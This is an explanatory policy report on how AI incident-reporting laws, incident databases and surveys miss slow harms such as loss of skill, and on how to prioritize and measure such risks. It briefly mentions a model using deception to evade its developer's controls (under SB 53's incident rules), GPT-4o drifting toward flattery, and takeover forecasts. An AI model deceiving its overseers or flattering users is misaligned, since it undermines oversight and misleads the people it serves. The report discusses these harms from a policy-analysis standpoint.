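California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this harm must arise "from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

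This wording excludes accumulated harm, however large. If a model contributed to one death a day for three years, almost 1,100 people would die, but this would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophic risk. Legislators chose to focus the law on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

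Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", including one type that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This is the closest these rules come to requiring reports of value drift in an AI system, but it would not cover a model that had drifted towards flattery, as GPT-4o did.

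The public will learn little from individual reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law, according to Counsel Stack. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the office must then report to the legislature every year. California's companion chatbot law is more useful for slow harm, because companies will have to report a count to a state office every year, even if nothing dramatic has happened, and the office will publish the data.

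The three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 also focus on dangerous models. As Transformer describes them, each would create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and allow the government to block a model. These powers depend on what a model can do in tests, and would not by themselves require anyone to track how years of ordinary use affect people. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a court would still have to identify an action and someone it had harmed.

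### Loss of skill under each rule

The Polish colonoscopy study shows how a large harm could escape all of these rules. The study could not establish whether lost skill caused the whole fall in adenoma detection, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of examinations. If it did, doctors in a country where they perform 100,000 examinations a year without AI would find adenomas in 6,000 fewer patients. Most adenomas never become cancerous, but if one in a hundred of the missed cases led to serious illness, 60 people a year would be harmed.

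| Rule | First obstacle | Obstacle that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule for high-risk systems | Makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights | The AI did not malfunction, and nobody can show which patients were harmed |
| EU rule for general-purpose models | A system that only marks growths on a screen is not a general-purpose model | The provider never sees examinations done without its product |
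| California's SB 53 | The system is far smaller than the models the law covers | The 60 illnesses come from thousands of examinations and not from a single incident |

The EU exempts medical devices from most AI incident reports because they have their own reporting rules. One of these, "trend reporting", requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents, even if none of them would be reportable alone. It is a good model for slow AI harms, but it covers problems with the device, and the patients here are harmed when the device is switched off.

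European rules would give a company 10 days to report a chatbot-linked death if it suspected that its general-purpose model was the cause, but a single death is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. An incident rule can therefore miss an acute harm as well as a slow one if it was written for a different kind of incident.

### What incident databases can record

Public databases use looser criteria than regulators do. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. It also has a category for "issues", meaning harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected. The OECD's monitor finds incidents mainly by searching news reports.

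The OECD's definition of an incident, as quoted by the European Commission, includes a "circumstance or series of events" and covers harm to communities. A gradual loss of local news to machine-written websites could therefore count. But a monitor that depends on the news will include this loss only after a journalist has written about it, so any attenuation in the media carries over to the monitor's database.

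The counts are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. AI may have become more harmful, more people may have used it, or reporters may have taken more interest in it. Calculating the number of incidents per use would require usage data, which companies rarely disclose in enough detail. A low count can also hide a growing problem, as it can in creeping crises.

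These databases are still useful for finding repeated events. If twenty lawyers in different cities file briefs with invented citations, no single court will see the pattern, but anyone can find it in a database. But a lawyer whose research skills have slowly declined won't appear there until something goes wrong in court.

### Assessments that don't wait for an incident

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for harm in advance. They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments cover effects on public debate, elections, fundamental rights, public health and people's mental well-being.

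The European Commission has already used the law to stop a product without an incident. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission was concerned that the rewards might be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risk before the launch. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards program from the EU, and in August the Commission made that commitment binding. The missing assessment was enough to open a case, so the Commission did not have to find a victim or prove that anyone had become addicted.

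This is the best evidence that a regulator can act on a slow harm early. But the rewards program was a feature with a launch date, so officials knew when the assessment should have taken place. They have no such date to go by when a chatbot becomes a little more agreeable with each update. The platforms also assess themselves. When they published their first reports in late 2024, civil society groups complained that the reports contained too little data for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards worked.

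Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, if an AI system is a very large platform or search engine, or part of one, officials are to begin with the assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act. The stated reason is that such services can cause "complex and large societal harms". The EU's AI Office can also order companies within its remit to give it access to their systems and keep data it needs. Such an order could preserve a baseline if officials suspect a problem before the company deletes the data. However, officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other, which may get in the way.

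The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, so the code covers some of the ways AI might affect shared knowledge. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but a company will fully assess loss of skill only if it decides that its own product poses that risk. Companies send their full reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, so the public can't tell what they have found about slow harms.

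### Surveys and usage records

Government surveys measure how quickly organizations are adopting AI. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 8 percent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Officials can use this rise to decide where to look for harm, but the rise is not itself a harm. Survey figures also depend on how the question is worded. When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI every two weeks in 2023, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. A company whose staff used chatbots only to write emails could truthfully answer no.

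Companies' own records come closer to showing what people hand over to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent within about eight months in 2025. A later report found that delegation had fallen somewhat. If a regulator had treated the rise as a warning, it would have had to decide within months whether the danger had passed. The figures could also have changed because Anthropic attracted different users or modified its product.

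Usage records have two larger weaknesses. Companies choose what to publish and when. OpenAI, for example, published its estimate of how many users were suicidal two months after the Raine family sued it. The records also don't show what users can still do without AI.

So far these instruments have detected rapid adoption, changing habits and one rewards program that a regulator considered too risky. They have not measured a decline in anyone's skills, influence or values. The most detailed evidence of such a decline is Chinese students' falling scores on closed-book exams that schools were holding anyway.

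### Four ways to detect a slow harm

Collecting baselines is most urgent, because nobody can go back and measure people before they used AI. A hospital could record how well its doctors perform before it introduces an AI system, and a newspaper could keep a sample of articles from before its reporters used chatbots. But this work has to be done before anyone knows whether there will be any harm to find, so managers have little reason to do it. It is mostly too late to collect baselines for chatbots in general. Researchers can still compare early adopters with organizations that adopt AI late, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

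A baseline also has to include enough examinations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, a researcher would need about 820 examinations from before the change and as many from after it. A fall of one percentage point would require about 31,600 from each period, because halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number needed. The true requirements would be higher, since these figures treat every examination as independent even though each doctor performs many of them. A single hospital could therefore notice a sharp fall in skill, but a slow decline might be visible only if many hospitals pooled their results.

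Panels that question or test the same people every year can separate a change in individuals from a change in who is using AI. They suit harms that no exam would reveal, such as a loss of influence at work or a change in values. But they must be funded for years, and people drop out. If 15 percent leave each year, a panel of 2,000 will have fewer than 900 of its original members after five years, and those who remain may be unusually conscientious people who also rely less on AI. New members can replace those who leave, but there will be no data on them from earlier years. Panels also can't correct for changes in the standards people use to judge their own lives as their values change.

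The most direct way to measure loss of skill is to have staff do a sample of their work without AI. This takes time, and in medicine it may also harm patients, because those examined without the AI get worse care if it really helps. It would be safer to have doctors look for growths in recorded examinations whose results are already known, but this wouldn't test how carefully they move the instrument. Employees may also fear that managers will use their scores against them, so reporting results for whole departments would probably reduce resistance. Any such test will miss skills its designers did not think to include.

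Oversight bodies can decide in advance how they will respond when a measurement changes. A health authority might commit to a review if unaided detection fell 3 points below its original level. Without such a commitment, officials can explain away each small decline. The comparison has to be with the original level, not the previous year's. If detection falls by 1 point a year, it will be 3 points below the original level in the third year, but a year-on-year comparison will never show a drop large enough to require a review.

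Thresholds produce false alarms. Suppose a hospital's results cross the threshold by chance in 5 percent of quarters. With 20 hospitals, that would mean about one unnecessary review every quarter, and officials would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. If the authority acted only after two bad quarters in a row, false alarms would fall to about one every five years, but a real decline would continue for at least three more months before anyone looked into it.

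Organizations can also game a threshold by testing only their best staff, or by changing the test so that new results can't be compared with old ones. An outside body would have to choose who takes the test and keep the questions stable. It would also need the power to order a review, because a hospital that has saved money by letting a skill decline has little reason to investigate itself.

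## Whether an underweighted risk deserves more resources

Measuring a slow harm costs money that could go towards hazards people already worry about. The main argument for spending it is that vivid events tend to attract attention, which tends to bring funding. If so, governments and charities will already have taken the best opportunities to reduce well-known risks, and the next dollar may do more good if spent on a risk that hardly anyone works on.

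Government priorities seem inconsistent. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) cites an estimate that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year without spending any more. American rules on steering columns and space heaters cost $100,000 for each life they saved, while rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million. The paper also cites a sceptical discussion of such figures. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that spending more on any particular neglected risk would be a good use of money.

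### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks down the good that an extra dollar does into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little the problem receives now, because an extra dollar is a bigger increase in a small budget. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* writes the factors as ratios:

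- Scale = good done ÷ share solved
- Tractability = share solved ÷ budget growth
- Neglectedness = budget growth ÷ extra dollars

When we multiply the three, the middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Risk | Deaths a year | Yearly spending | Share of deaths prevented by doubling spending | Lives saved by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
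| Famous | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10% | 1 |
| Neglected and tractable | 4,000 | $10 million | 10% | 40 |
| Neglected and hard | 4,000 | $10 million | 0.1% | 0.4 |

An extra $1 million increases spending on the famous risk by 0.1 percent and on the neglected risk by 10 percent. If doubling either budget prevents 10 percent of that risk's deaths, and smaller increases prevent proportionally fewer, the $1 million prevents 0.01 percent of the famous risk's 10,000 deaths, or one, and 1 percent of the neglected risk's 4,000 deaths, or 40. The money saves far more lives when spent on the neglected risk, although that risk kills fewer than half as many people. But if doubling the neglected risk's budget would prevent only 0.1 percent of its deaths, the $1 million would save 0.4 lives there and would do more good spent on the famous risk. The $1 million saves the same number of lives on either risk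 if doubling the neglected risk's budget prevents 0.25 percent of its deaths.

Ageing is an example of a neglected problem that may be too hard to solve. According to 80,000 Hours, it causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but very few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think such efforts would fail. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only if people neglect the problem for bad reasons.

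Gradual disempowerment might be a similar case. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear which measures against it would work best, and that there may be no good solution, which it lists as a reason not to prioritize the problem. Loss of skill looks more tractable, because regulators already require pilots and reactor operators to stay in practice. Its scale is more doubtful than its tractability, since researchers don't yet know how much skill experienced workers lose.

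Neglect is also easy to exaggerate. 80,000 Hours counts only work aimed directly at a problem, and adjusts for indirect work when it estimates tractability. Few people work on gradual disempowerment by name, but unions that defend jobs may be reducing it unintentionally. Defining a problem narrowly can also mislead. AI-related loss of skill in colonoscopy gets far less money than patient safety, but it is also a much smaller problem, so comparisons should use the same definition for scale as for neglect.

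*Against neglectedness* argues that neglect is much weaker evidence than even a brief look at the problem itself. It also argues that the framework doesn't suit problems where work achieves little until every necessary part is in place. Measuring a slow decline in skill could be such a problem, because the first hospital's records may reveal nothing until many others have pooled theirs. In that case, the first million dollars would do less good than the tenth.

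### Does being ignored make a risk important?

Neglect of a risk is usually a sign that the risk is minor, though people who think society is overlooking it may be tempted to read the neglect as a sign that it matters. Suppose that 10 out of 100 risks are serious, and that people ignore half of the serious ones and 90 percent of the minor ones. They will ignore 5 serious risks and 81 minor ones, so an ignored risk has about a 6 percent chance of being serious, compared with 10 percent for a risk chosen at random.

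Now suppose that the serious risks are slow and invisible, so people ignore 90 percent of those as well. An ignored risk then has a 10 percent chance of being serious, the same as any other risk. So when a risk has the features that lead to attenuation, public silence about it is not reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger either. Silence would be evidence of danger only if people ignored serious risks more often than minor ones. That could happen if, for example, companies worked hardest to hide their worst hazards, but someone would have to show that they did.

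A claim of hidden harm can also become impossible to refute. If nobody complains about gradual disempowerment, a believer can say that people haven't noticed it. If people complain about losing their jobs, the believer can say they have noticed only a symptom, and if public services improve, that the improvement is hiding the loss of control. Any of these explanations could be true, but no outcome is good evidence for the claim if every possible outcome would support it.

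Proponents can avoid this problem by making specific predictions in advance. They should say which measurement will change, for whom, by how much, by when and compared with which group. They should also say what result would make them lower their estimate. They should settle on a benchmark estimate of the harm before they look at polls or news coverage, because otherwise they can keep raising it until any response looks too weak.

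A proponent of spending more on loss of skill might predict that doctors' unaided detection rates will fall by at least 3 percentage points within two years of their hospitals adopting AI, compared with rates at hospitals randomly assigned to adopt it later. If a large trial found a fall of less than 1 point, the proponent should accept that the loss was small over that period. For gradual disempowerment, a proponent might predict that laws will follow public opinion less closely in countries where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages fastest.

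Two years of data can't refute a claim about the next thirty, but a proponent can still name an early sign to look for. If there is no such sign, the claim may still be true, but we have to judge it on its reasoning alone. Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds before the harm is complete. Many of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed concerned real risks, so calling a warning a false alarm is not enough.

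### Availability cascades

Even if everyone accepts a measurement of harm, someone has to decide how much that harm matters compared with others. Kuran and Sunstein think public pressure is a poor guide to this because of what they call availability cascades. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is known as the availability heuristic. When one person expresses a fear, some listeners adopt it because they assume the speaker knows something. Others repeat it, or hide their doubts, because they want approval. Each repetition makes the fear easier to recall, so more people come to believe it.

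Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or steer this process "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and their motives may be selfish or generous. One of the article's main examples is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls that caused a national scare in the late 1970s. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, scientists soon found that the alleged health hazards were essentially unfounded, but the government still committed billions of dollars to cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Both the fear and the program persisted twenty years later. People who doubted the danger had little reason to say so, because speaking up would have made each of them unpopular without changing many minds.

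Silence can spread in the same way. If the first reports about a site describe minor contamination, anyone who sounds the alarm looks foolish, and others learn to keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this could happen with rape. If people dismiss women who report it, fewer women will do so, the crime will seem rarer, and the next victim will be even less likely to come forward. A similar cascade could attenuate an AI risk if, for example, programmers who notice that they can no longer find errors unaided say nothing for fear of seeming incompetent, and each therefore believes the others are coping.

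To limit harmful cascades, Kuran and Sunstein would insulate regulators from sudden public demands. They propose a congressional committee to rank risks, outside review of the evidence behind new rules, and wider use of cost-benefit analysis. They also want a public website that gives the best estimate of each risk and sets out both sides where scientists disagree. They aim partly to free regulators to deal with serious risks that the public ignores. Cost-benefit analysis can support strict rules, as it did when the United States phased out lead in petrol.

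Kuran and Sunstein cautiously favour laws that let food producers seek damages from people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. Twelve states had such laws by 1999. These laws could make attenuation worse because, as Kuran and Sunstein concede, the mere possibility of a lawsuit might silence people who know about a real danger.

### Whose judgment should count

Sunstein later argued in *Laws of Fear* that politically insulated experts should have more authority over risk. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) replies that people's fears often express their idea of a good society. It calls this "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce one's cultural outlook. If so, experts who set aside public fears as errors also remove the public's values from the law. Kahan and colleagues also argue that culture helps explain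 why experts disagree with one another. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions as the result of limited reasoning.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted that the government need not regulate bicycles before coal-fired power plants, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. In their view, people may reasonably find some deaths less acceptable than others, as long as they still do after looking carefully at the facts. Kahan and colleagues concede that keeping such decisions away from politics might protect the law from bitter fights over whose vision of society should win. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how to tell whether a preference reflects people's values or a mistake.

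Experts also make mistakes. The economists Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies distorted by behavioral and political biases. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge research showing that in fields where prediction is very difficult, experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than ordinary people who realize how little they know. Forecasting the social effects of AI is probably such a field.

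Insulating regulators would do little to settle priorities among AI risks, because the experts disagree. They would still have to choose between Christiano's forecast of a high risk of takeover within three years and METR's judgment that the present risk is low, so who runs the agency could matter more than any evidence it collects.

Slovic's criticism that experts leave out legitimate values applies to the Delphi panel's severity scale, which omitted lost skills and emotional dependence. But public judgment can't correct every omission, because people can't apply their values to a risk they have never heard of. And if AI is changing those values, today's majority opinion may be part of the harm.

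It would be sensible for experts to measure whether doctors are losing skills and for the public to decide how much that matters. This division works less well for gradual disempowerment and takeover, where the dispute is over forecasts. For those risks, officials could publish the competing estimates and the assumptions behind each, as Kuran and Sunstein's proposed website would have done. Publishing only an average would hide the disagreement that voters need to understand.

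### Raising alarm

The most obvious response to an attenuated risk is to publicize it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately using the availability heuristic to build support for AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, while extinction came last in every demographic group. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbot-linked suicides appeared in August 2025.

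They recommend telling vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", which Kuran and Sunstein would call an availability campaign. It might lead to good laws, since Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can draw attention to neglected problems. But it would also make one kind of harm seem more common than it is, and the resulting laws might protect teenagers from chatbots but do nothing about slower harms. A message test also can't show whether people would still be campaigning a year later.

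Alarm also does direct harm. In 1989 a report that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer frightened parents across the United States. Kuran and Sunstein consider the report vastly exaggerated. They describe parents who lost sleep and had their children tested for no good reason, and apple growers who lost many millions of dollars.

The evidence that alarm about one AI risk displaces attention from others is weaker. A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need evidence. For example, talk of catastrophe would have to cause the investment and hype that critics blame on it, and that hype would have to reduce work on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no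 such trade-off in individuals' worries, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Repeated warnings might also tire people out, but the evidence for this is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite open letters and an international summit, while about 60 percent of people in various polls kept saying they were concerned about losing control of AI. Given the low searches, the warnings seem never to have gotten much response, which is different from people growing tired of them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. To show fatigue, researchers would have to warn the same people repeatedly and see whether later warnings had less effect.

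Raising more alarm about slow AI harms that people already worry about, such as loss of skill, probably adds little. Radon researchers found that warning people who had already decided to test their homes hardly increased the number who ordered a test kit.

### Measuring first

A funder who isn't sure that a risk is serious can pay to measure it before paying for a remedy. The value of the information is how much it improves the expected result of the funder's decision.

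In this invented example, a health authority could spend $20 million to have its doctors practice regularly without AI. The program would prevent $100 million of harm if AI is causing a serious loss of skill, and none otherwise. A study would detect a serious loss 80 percent of the time when there is one, and wrongly report one 10 percent of the time when there isn't. The table gives the expected net benefit in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the study.

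| Chance that the loss is serious | Start the program now | Study first, if waiting does no harm | Study first, if waiting halves the harm the program can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 10 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

With a 10 percent chance of serious loss, starting now has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 million, so without a study the authority should do nothing. A study has an 8 percent chance of correctly reporting a serious loss, for a net gain of $80 million, and a 9 percent chance of raising a false alarm, which wastes $20 million. Its expected benefit is 0.08 × 80 − 0.09 × 20 = $4.6 million, so the authority should pay up to that amount for it.

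If there is a 30 percent chance that the loss is serious, the authority would start the program even without a study. The study is still worth up to $7.8 million if waiting does no harm, because it could save the authority from paying for a useless program. But if waiting halves the harm the program can prevent, studying first has an expected yield of only $5.8 million, compared with $10 million for starting now. The authority should then start the program at once, even though the loss is probably not serious.

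A study doesn't help an authority decide if it would make the same decision whatever the study found, though the study can have other benefits, such as providing a baseline for later studies. Officials can also call for more research to put off a decision, which is a reason to commit in advance to how they will act on each result. 80,000 Hours says that a problem nobody has worked on may turn out to be easier to solve than people thought. This may apply to gradual disempowerment, where it guesses that more research is the best way to help.

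### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for acting early is strongest when a harm would be hard to reverse. Koçak and colleagues found that six of the podcast guests they studied blamed complacency and denial for delays in AI safety. The guests argued that people respond only to immediate crises, and that waiting for one would be too late. If nobody can still do a job without AI, or if citizens can no longer influence the state, proving the harm later may not help anyone undo it.

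But precautions can also do harm, as Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?*. For example, having doctors regularly practice without AI may preserve their skills at the expense of some patients. A missed cancer can be as irreversible as a lost skill, so appealing to irreversibility doesn't settle which harm to guard against.

Some proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment could contribute to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, along with rules requiring human oversight. The taxes would slow the concentration of wealth, but they would also make the state depend more on AI companies and less on its citizens' wages for revenue, a danger the same researchers describe.

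The best early measures are therefore cheap ones that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small. Schools can keep closed-book exams, AI companies can keep old versions of their models for comparison, and hospitals can keep enough staff practised in working without AI to cope with an outage. Expensive measures, such as reserving whole occupations for humans, need stronger evidence or a much greater potential loss to justify them. Legislators could also give these measures an expiry date, so that a rule against a harm that never appeared would lapse unless its supporters could defend it again with newer evidence.
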